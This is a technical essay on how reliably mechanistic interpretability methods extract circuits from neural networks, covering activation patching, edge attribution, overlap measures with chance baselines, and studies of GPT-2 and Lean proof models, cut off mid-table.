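# Which Descriptions of a Neural Network's Mechanism Survive a Change of Extraction Method

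## What does it mean to summarise a mechanism, and what can change in the extraction?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, rather than by its inputs and outputs alone. Anyone with a copy of a network can record every number it computes on a given sentence. But GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model used in much of this research, has about 117 million weights, and a full record of its arithmetic is too long for a person to understand. Researchers therefore summarise the computation by picking one behaviour, searching for the parts of the network that produce it, and reporting those parts, or the job they do, as the mechanism.

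Any summary of a mechanism has a level of description, meaning the kind of unit it uses, and an extraction, meaning the whole procedure that produced it from the network and a task. Both involve choices, which start to matter when someone compares two summaries, because a difference between them may come from the networks or from the procedure.

### The running example

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built IOI prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting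 scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. The gap presumably comes from the prompts and the scoring rule, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score a third word above both.

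GPT-2 small first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Twelve layers follow, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{12} \text{head}_{\ell,j}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

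Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. To update a position, the head compares its query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, weights each position by how well its key matches, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP block transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits.

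Components only add to the stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. The network can therefore be drawn as a computation graph whose nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input embedding and the output logits, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges, treating a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. Of these edges, 31,320 run into the head inputs, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. The graph depends partly on the researcher's choices, since the same network would have 11,611 edges if each head had one input.

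### Five levels of description

The shortest account of IOI is Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

At the level of nodes, the account consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one. Induction Heads get the same information indirectly, using Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they reduce the attention that the Name Mover Heads pay to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads have the opposite effect, making "Mary" less likely. Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying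 only when researchers disable the regular Name Mover Heads.

An edge-level description also specifies which components read from which. For example, one edge runs from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an S-Inhibition Head, into the query of head 9.9, a Name Mover. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) translated the hand-made IOI account into 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. A set of nodes or edges like this is a circuit, a subgraph that reproduces much of the model's behaviour on a task when researchers ablate everything else (overwrite it with uninformative values).

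Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is the reason for the next level down. A feature is a direction in the space of activity that is active on few inputs and, ideally, stands for one concept. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity $h$ of one site in the model. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, an encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, a decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$, and training minimises

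$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h).$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching column of the decoder is its direction. With an expansion factor of 8, a common choice, an activity vector of 768 numbers yields 6,144 features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the attention layers of GPT-2 small and found name-mover features in the later layers. Each of these features strongly raises the logit of one name, and its activity traces back to earlier occurrences of that name in the text.

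A subspace is a set of directions that researchers treat as one unit, regardless of the axes chosen within it. In the IOI task, the relevant subspace carries the position of a name, first or second in the opening clause. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a single direction that carries this information faithfully. It was found with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activity along it changes the output as intended. The paper also reports a direction in the layer 8 MLP block that changes the output under a swap but is an illusion, because one part of it varies with the input but has no path to the output, while the other part could affect the output but is dormant in normal use.

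### Activation patching

Nearly all of these accounts rest on one experiment, activation patching. It takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a prompt without the crucial information; Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The patched run uses the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activity on one node or edge $e$ with its value from the corrupted run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of $e$ is the change in a loss $L$, for example minus the logit difference:

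$$S(e) = L\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})\big) - L(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" marks a value the experimenter imposes. A large positive score means the model relied on $e$. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this direction noising and use it to test whether a component is necessary. The reverse, denoising, restores a clean value inside a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when a network has redundant components. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup heads had taken over.

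*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives "interchange intervention" as another name for the technique. It is useful to reserve that name for a more demanding version, in which the researcher uses a proposed algorithm to predict the new output in advance. Suppose the second prompt is "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and the researcher moves the activity of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from there into the Mary-and-John run. If these heads transmit the repeated name itself, they signal "avoid Anna", which should have little effect on the choice between Mary and John. If they transmit the name's position, they signal "avoid the first name", and the model should now favour "John".

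Wang and colleagues ran tests of this kind. Patching the S-Inhibition Heads cut the logit difference. Altering the position had at least 88% of that effect, while altering the name but not the position had less than 8%. For these heads, "skip the place where the repeated name first appeared" is a better algorithm than "skip the name John", although both fit the three steps above. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the general theory and a score, interchange intervention accuracy, for how often the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

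Patching also yields the standard test of a whole circuit. Let $i_e$ be 1 for edges inside the circuit and 0 for the rest. Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt but give every node $v$ the input

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output in the corrupted run. If the circuit then scores $m$ on the task, and the full model scores $b$ on clean and $b'$ on corrupted prompts, faithfulness is $(m-b')/(b-b')$: 1 for a circuit that matches the model, 0 for one that does no better than the corrupted input.

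With a somewhat different ablation and no correction for $b'$, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. But a highly faithful circuit may not be the only one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, where either circuit is perfectly faithful on its own but leaves out half of the mechanism.

### How extraction methods choose edges

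Hand analysis of the kind that produced the 26 heads takes months of expert attention and does not scale, so most later work automates the choice of edges. The simplest automatic method to describe is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the full graph $G$, works backwards from the output, and tries deleting each edge in turn from the current subgraph $H$. The deletion becomes permanent if

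$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the subgraph's predictions differ from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the user sets. Every test requires another run of the model. Whether an edge is kept also depends on which edges have already been removed, so when two edges are redundant, the order of testing can determine which one stays.

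Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the patching experiment with a straight-line estimate of its result. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is the change in activity times the slope of the loss:

$$S_{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimated scores for all edges at once, and the user keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that these estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The method fails where the loss is flat at the clean input but not a little further along. It also cannot use the KL divergence, because the slope of the KL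 divergence is zero at the unpatched model.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients or EAP-IG, takes the slope at several points on the way from the corrupted to the clean input and averages:

$$S_{IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts as token vectors, which the method can blend. Using $m = 5$ steps was enough. The circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On IOI, however, with the logit difference as the metric, faithfulness stalled near 0.6 for both methods, while circuits from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8.

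Learned masks dispense with scoring edges one at a time. In Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, every edge from $j$ to $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and node $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} m_{ji}\, y_j + (1-m_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\Big),$$

with $\tilde y_j$ the corrupted activity. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while a penalty drives the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for instance at 0.5. Unlike EAP, this procedure can register that one edge matters only in the presence of another. The price is a training run with random draws and settings of its own.

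### What can vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit extraction as a statistical estimate in three steps: scoring every edge on every pair of clean and corrupted prompts, averaging the scores over the dataset, and applying a selection rule. Researchers can vary something in each step, as well as the model itself.

- **Data sample.** The target is an average over all possible IOI sentences, and the researcher has a few hundred or a thousand. Templates count too: Bhaskar and colleagues use one version of IOI with a single template and another with 30.
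- **Corrupted input.** Hanna and colleagues change one name, whereas Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if only the second "John" changes, all activity before it is identical in both runs. What a Previous Token Head writes just after the first "John" then has a difference of exactly zero, and patching gives it no credit. The three-name corruption exposes it.
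- **Ablation type.** The overwriting value can be zero, an average, noise, or the activity on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts six separate choices here, among them whether to ablate nodes or edges and whether to do so at all token positions. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six.
- **Scoring method.** This covers exact patching, EAP, EAP-IG or masks, and also the output measure. When Conmy and colleagues optimised for logit difference on IOI, ACDC missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower it.
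- **Cut-off.** ACDC has $\tau$, EAP has $k$, and masks have a target sparsity and a rounding point. Hanna and colleagues aim for 1–2% of edges and at least 85% faithfulness, which on GPT-2 small means roughly 325 to 650 edges.
- **Extractor seed.** Masks and sparse autoencoders start from random values and see their data in random order, so a second run with identical settings can end elsewhere.
- **Training seed.** This is the randomness in training the model under study: its initial weights and the order of its training text.

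Of these changes, only a new training seed alters the network being studied, since the other six alter how the circuit is extracted. Suppose one group extracts an IOI circuit from one copy of a model using the three-name corruption, and a second group uses the one-name corruption on a copy trained from another seed. If the Previous Token Heads appear only in the first circuit, we can't conclude that the second copy lacks them, because the different corruption could explain their absence.

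Using identical settings on both models removes that error but not the effects of sampling and the extractor seed. It can also create the opposite error. If two models differ only in how they handle the opening clause, the one-name corruption hides the difference, and their circuits may look alike. A summary must therefore be both reliable and discriminating before it can support a comparison. Reliability is agreement between repeated summaries of the same mechanism, which researchers can test by repeating the extraction on a single model. Discrimination is the ability to differ when the mechanisms differ, and testing it requires models whose mechanisms researchers already know to be different.

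Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria even with unlimited data. The model with two parallel circuits shows how non-identifiability can happen. An extraction method could return one circuit on one run and the other on the next, and both would pass the test of faithfulness.

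What counts as "the same mechanism" also depends on the level of description. Heads within a layer add their outputs, so their numbering is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect head 9.9 in one copy to match head 9.9 in a copy trained from another seed. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations match as well. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a small set of heads that acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. This could be the same three-step algorithm implemented in different parts, or a different algorithm.

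## How is agreement between two summaries measured, and how much arises by chance?

"GPT-2 small uses its layers" is a perfectly reliable summary of the IOI mechanism, because anyone who repeats the extraction will reach it again with any data, scoring method or seed. But it is equally true of every other task and every other transformer, so it doesn't distinguish this mechanism from any other. A full list of the weights is too specific, because it differs between any two separately trained models, even if both run the same algorithm.

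Psychologists have the same problem with people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly every participant shows it in every study. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks people in the same order twice, and they compute the intraclass correlation

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{between people}}}{V_{\text{between people}} + V_{\text{between sessions}} + V_{\text{error}}}.$$

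An effect of nearly equal size in everyone is ideal for an experiment, but it makes the variance between people, the numerator of the ICC, small. The ICC then falls even if the measurement error stays the same, so a low value can come from noisy measurement or from a lack of real differences between people.

Bridgeford, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Eliminating accidental deviations to minimize generalization error and maximize replicability*, offer a version that works for brain scans and other complex data, and it carries over to circuits. Take $n$ items, measure each twice, and compute all distances between the $N = 2n$ measurements. Then count the cases $f$ in which a measurement of another item lies closer than the repeat of the same item:

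$$\text{Discr} = 1 - \frac{f}{N(N-2)}.$$

With two models and two extractions from each, there are eight such comparisons. One wrong comparison gives a score of 0.875, and random circuits average 0.5. For "uses its layers", every distance is zero, so the repeat extraction is never closer than the other model's. Bridgeford and colleagues add that a repeatable measurement may still not measure what it is supposed to. Two models might differ consistently in a way unrelated to how they solve the task.

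Test cases with a known answer are therefore needed. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their extraction method found different circuits. Component-level circuits in ordinary language models can fail a comparable test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit hurts performance on a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit, because both circuits consist largely of the same MLP layers. The shared components matter causally, but a summary that lists them does little to distinguish how the model performs one task from how it performs the other.

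### Sets of edges and heads

Most comparisons of circuits use the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose both sets are random draws of $k$ items from $N$. Each item in $A$ has a probability $k/N$ of also being in $B$, so the sets share $k^2/N$ items on average, and

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

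Two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, share about 1.2 edges on average, for an overlap of about 0.003. Two random top-ten lists of its 144 heads share about 0.7 heads on average, for an overlap of about 0.036. An observed overlap of 0.11 would be remarkable for the edges. For the heads, it means two in common, and about one in seven random pairs of lists share at least that many. About 2% of random pairs share three or more.

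A permutation test does this calculation by drawing many random pairs and counting how often they match or beat the observed overlap. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies one to language models before and after instruction tuning. The 95th percentile of the random overlaps is about 0.05 for sets of ten nodes (a single shared node gives 1/19) and about zero for sets of 50 edges. The observed overlaps are far higher. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) instead sets the length of the list at $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of heads, so that chance gives about one shared head. For GPT-2 small, the list would contain twelve heads.

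Another option is to build the correction into the measure. Statisticians who select useful input variables for a model have long compared such lists, and *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names two measures as the most widely accepted: Jaccard and Kuncheva's index. For $o$ shared items the latter is

$$KI = \frac{oN - k^2}{k(N-k)},$$

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists. Two top-ten lists with five heads in common have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 and, with 144 heads to choose from, a Kuncheva index of 0.46. If there are only 12 candidates, two lists of ten must share at least eight. Their Jaccard overlap is then at least 0.67, yet at eight shared items the Kuncheva index is −0.2, slightly worse than luck. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) lists correction for chance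 among the properties that a stability measure should have, and plain Jaccard lacks it. Jaccard also penalises a difference in size: a 325-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 650-edge one scores only 0.5.

Random circuits overlap far more when they are compared by the components their edges touch than by the edges themselves. Every head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 possible edges, so a random 200-edge circuit touches about 93% of the heads. Two such circuits have an edge overlap of 0.003 but a head overlap of about 0.86. With 1,000 random edges, the probability of missing a given head is about one in 400,000, and node overlap is practically 1. Published node overlaps need to be compared with this baseline.

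Brain imaging shows the same effect. In *Basic Units of Inter-Individual Variation in Resting State Connectomes*, single connections between brain regions had a mean intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.54 across two scanning sessions, while 100 components built from many connections had a mean ICC of 0.77. Randomly scrambled versions of those components had 0.65, so about half of the gain came from aggregation alone.

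### Rankings, directions and subspaces

Jaccard overlap ignores the order within a list and everything below the cut-off. A rank correlation uses the whole list and has a chance level of zero, but it gives a swap among the least important heads as much weight as a swap at the top. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) puts most weight on the top. If the two top-$d$ lists share $o_d$ items, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-w)\sum_{d \ge 1} w^{d-1}\,\frac{o_d}{d},$$

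where $w$, often 0.9, sets how fast the weight declines. For two random rankings $o_d/d$ averages $d/N$, and the sum comes to about $1/(N(1-w))$. That is 0.07 for 144 heads. For a list of only 16 items, rescaled so that identical rankings score 1, it is about 0.4.

Each feature is a direction, so researchers match features by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. The best match among 6,144 random directions has an average cosine of about 0.14. This baseline is low and easy to beat, because activity in a real network concentrates in some directions, and the features of any two autoencoders trained on it will tend to lie there. Random directions with the same covariance as the activity make a stricter baseline.

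The score also depends on the matching rule. Suppose one autoencoder has a single feature for first names and another has five, each for a different kind of first name. Best matching may pair all five with the single feature and count them all as reproduced, while one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. Best matching can also give different scores depending on which autoencoder the researcher starts from.

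For two subspaces of $s$ dimensions each, with orthonormal bases $U$ and $V$, a common measure is the share of one that lies inside the other:

$$\frac{1}{s}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2.$$

The subspace overlap score equals 1 for identical subspaces and does not depend on the axes chosen inside them. A random direction's squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all $d$ dimensions, so a random $s$-dimensional subspace captures on average $s/d$ of it, and the same fraction of the variance of another subspace's activity. In 768 dimensions, the score expected by chance is 0.013 for ten-dimensional subspaces and 0.5 for 384-dimensional ones, so raw subspace scores also need correcting for chance.

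A measure with a low chance level may still fail to discriminate. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) evaluates measures of similarity between whole representations by their sensitivity to important changes and their specificity against unimportant ones. On one set of hard cases, none of the measures does better than chance at predicting how the networks differ in behaviour.

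### Matching units across training runs

Counting shared heads makes sense when both summaries describe the same model. Head numbers are arbitrary across separately trained models, so a matching number is not evidence that two heads correspond.

*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formal statement. Let $W_i$ be the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\sigma_i$ a reordering of that layer's neurons. Replacing every $W_i$ by

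$$\sigma_i W_i \sigma_{i-1}^{-1}$$

Reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layers leaves its output unchanged for every input, as long as the weights are reordered to match. For layer $i$, the permutation matrix $\sigma_i$ reorders the rows of the weight matrix that produces the neurons, and the columns of the next layer's weight matrix are reordered in the same way. Attention heads can also be reordered. Twelve heads have about 479 million orderings, and GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, so there are about $10^{104}$ ways to renumber its heads without changing its predictions.

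*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if the initial weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to end at any reordered copy of a given network. Two runs could therefore learn the same mechanism and still agree on head numbers only by luck. If both circuits use three heads in some 12-head layer, their expected overlap in that layer is 3/21, or 0.14. The chance baseline should be computed within each layer, because heads can trade places within a layer but not between layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes a baseline of this kind.

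If one model was trained from the other, as with the instruction-tuned models in *Rewired or Gated?*, a unit's number refers to the same unit in both. Otherwise the units must be matched first. *Convergent Learning* (2015) pairs units of separately trained networks whose activity correlates most strongly over the same inputs. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) compares matching by activity with matching by weights and finds that matching by activity is generally more robust. Matching also raises the agreement expected by chance, because the best of many pairings will look good even between unrelated networks. It is safer to choose the pairs on one set of inputs and score them on another.

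### Dense and sparse models on proof steps

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much these details can matter. Their models predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a typical problem, proofs of $p$, $q$ and an irrelevant $d$ are given, and the goal is to prove $(p \wedge q) \vee r$. The correct step joins the proofs of $p$ and $q$, then chooses the left side of the "or". Four atomic tasks need one rule each, and five compositional tasks combine rules. The rules stay fixed while names and distractors vary at random, so the researchers know which subskills each task needs.

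The models have eight layers of 128 heads and about 416 million parameters. Some are dense, and others are weight-sparse, with, for example, 75% of their weights held at zero. The sparse models follow *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which found that sparse training yields much smaller circuits. After supervised training, most models went through reinforcement learning on the compositional tasks.

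Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph. The core circuit is a compact set of attention channels and MLP neurons that preserves the model's prediction when they ablate the other candidates. The extended support graph adds the components that read, route and write information around it. The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest graph they tried that keeps the loss within a set limit. To compare models, they ranked heads by how many selected edges pass through each, and sorted edges into bundles by layer, component type and relation to the atomic circuits. The main comparison covers prompts that both the dense and the 75%-sparse model solved.

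| Comparison | Top-ten Jaccard | Baseline | What the baseline draws from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, dense and sparse, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.199 | the 31 heads that appeared in any list |
| Heads, dense and sparse, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.005 | all 1,024 heads |
| Heads ranked by measured effect on the loss | 0.006 | 0.005 | all 1,024 heads |
| Edge bundles, dense and sparse | 0.163 | 0.126 | all listed bundles, with equal odds |
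| Edge bundles, dense and sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 | all listed bundles, weighted by score |
| Edge bundles, dense model extracted twice | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.6 | each extraction's own candidates |
| Edge bundles, sparse model extracted twice | 0.78–0.80 | 0.75–0.77 | each extraction's own candidates |

An overlap of 0.666 means that the two lists of ten heads had about eight in common, and it exceeded its baseline with $p < 0.001$. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists filled up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the graphs or scores, the lists had only about half a head in common on average. The significance test did not detect the problem because its random lists did not go through the same tie-breaking rule.

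Sheng and Fu's comparisons across training seeds support the same conclusion. Two 90%-sparse models from different seeds had an average head overlap of 0.953, with ties broken by head number. If the seeds gave independent initial weights, the models' mechanisms can't explain this overlap, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary (permutation symmetry). Chance agreement on the numbers would be only 0.04 even if all ten heads were in the same layer of 128. The head scores do contain some information. Of the 90 heads selected across the nine tasks, 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 with the largest effect under ablation, compared with about nine expected from random choice. But when Sheng and Fu ranked heads directly by that effect, the dense and sparse lists had only one head in common across all nine tasks.

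Whether the agreement between edge bundles significantly exceeds chance depends on the baseline. The observed value of 0.163 is just significant against bundles drawn with equal probability ($p = 0.04$). But some bundles score highly in almost any graph, and a baseline that accounts for this gives 0.155 ($p = 0.32$). I would trust the stricter baseline. Raw values can't be compared between settings because the baseline also changes. In the supervised models, the dense–sparse overlap was 0.137 with eight layers and 0.408 with four, while the baselines were 0.139 and 0.395.

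Repeated extractions on a single model had an agreement of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, most of that agreement was unavoidable because there were few candidates from which to choose ten. On either set of prompts, at most one of its 18 comparisons was individually significant, compared with six and eight for the dense model. The order of the bundles was more consistent than the choice of ten, with a rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

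Whether the low overlap between the dense and sparse models shows that they use different mechanisms depends partly on whether they started from the same weights. In Gao and colleagues' procedure, a sparse model starts fully dense and loses its weights gradually, so both models could have started from the same weights. Sheng and Fu used training seed 123 for both models in the main comparison, but do not state that the initial weights were identical. If the initial weights differed, head numbers would not correspond between the models, and we would expect the same low head overlap even if the mechanism were the same. If the initial weights were identical, the low overlap would suggest that different heads came to perform the task during training, but the models could still share an algorithm. Edge bundles do not use head numbers, so renumbering can't explain their low overlap, but the same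 operation carried out one layer later would count as a mismatch.

Graph size was steadier. Sheng and Fu started reinforcement learning from models trained on all tasks, only atomic tasks or only compositional ones, and ranked these three conditions by the share of components in their graphs. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the core extraction, and when they split each head's query and key into separate nodes in the other two graphs. But it sometimes changed with the loss budget. The all-tasks condition had the largest pruning graphs at the tightest budget, while the atomic-only condition had the largest at the four looser ones. Similar size is also weak evidence that two circuits agree, since circuits with no component in common can be equally large.

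A more informative measure is the "bridge", the part of a compositional task's core circuit that lies outside the circuits of its atomic parts. Models that started from training on all tasks gained the most from reinforcement learning (25 to 31 points on compositional problems) and had the largest bridges (16% to 34% of the circuit, compared with at most 5% in other models). In one 75%-sparse model, ablating the bridge reduced accuracy on all five compositional tasks, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. Ablating a smaller number of non-bridge components reduced accuracy to at most 8.5% on the compositional tasks and 41% on the atomic ones. So, at least in that model, the bridge is used to combine rules but isn't needed to apply them individually. In the dense model, removing nearly 54,000 bridge components did not change accuracy on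 one compositional task.

Sheng and Fu propose that every circuit study state which graph it reports, the extraction rule and threshold, whether queries and keys are separate nodes, the level at which it compares circuits, and any control experiments. Their result on attention heads is a good reason to add the tie-breaking rule and the exact baseline to that list.

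## How far do a circuit's edges change with the data, the estimator and the threshold?

The effect of a single edge varies considerably between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and on Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5). For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the coefficient often exceeded 1. EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

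This variation doesn't make the average useless. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of an edge's mean score, as a fraction of that mean, is

$$\frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so 100 prompts give about 5% for exact patching and 10% for EAP with a coefficient of 1. The trouble starts when the method turns scores into a circuit. Edges just inside the cut-off score almost the same as edges just outside it, and a shift of a few percent can swap them. More prompts reduce this noise, but they do nothing about the error in EAP's straight-line approximation.

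### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much of the variation reaches the finished circuit by running EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. To vary the data, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original with replacement, so that each left out about 37% of the prompts and repeated others. They also generated new datasets and, separately, paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases.

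The bootstrap does worst, which is odd because it only reuses prompts from the original dataset, and the spread between resamples approximates the spread between fresh samples of the same size. The bootstrap runs probably started from different prompts than the other runs. On IOI, circuits from the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. Resampling alone can't quadruple the average error. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that the bootstrap exposes sampling noise, while the mechanism holds up better when the wording changes.

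The three averages also cover different cases, because the paraphrase test leaves out subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The bootstrap looks even worse there, but if the prompts differed, the gap does not measure the effect of resampling, so it is no evidence that rewording a task matters less than redrawing the sample.

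Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At an overlap of 0.8, two 20-edge circuits share about 18 edges. Only one of their eight combinations passes, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the circuit is a single edge and the overlap is exactly 1.00. On IOI, GPT-2 small reaches 0.67. The threshold is a reasonable check on sampling noise, but a circuit that explains very little can still pass it.

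### Changing the estimator

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Llama model on two tasks. "Overlap" is measured against the median circuit, which is one of the seven. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict differently. "Two-point" averages the slope at only the clean and the corrupted input.

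| Estimator, aggregation, ablation | Greater-Than edges | Overlap | Error | IOI edges | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, other prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, other prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, other prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
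| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, other prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Two-point, sum, other prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

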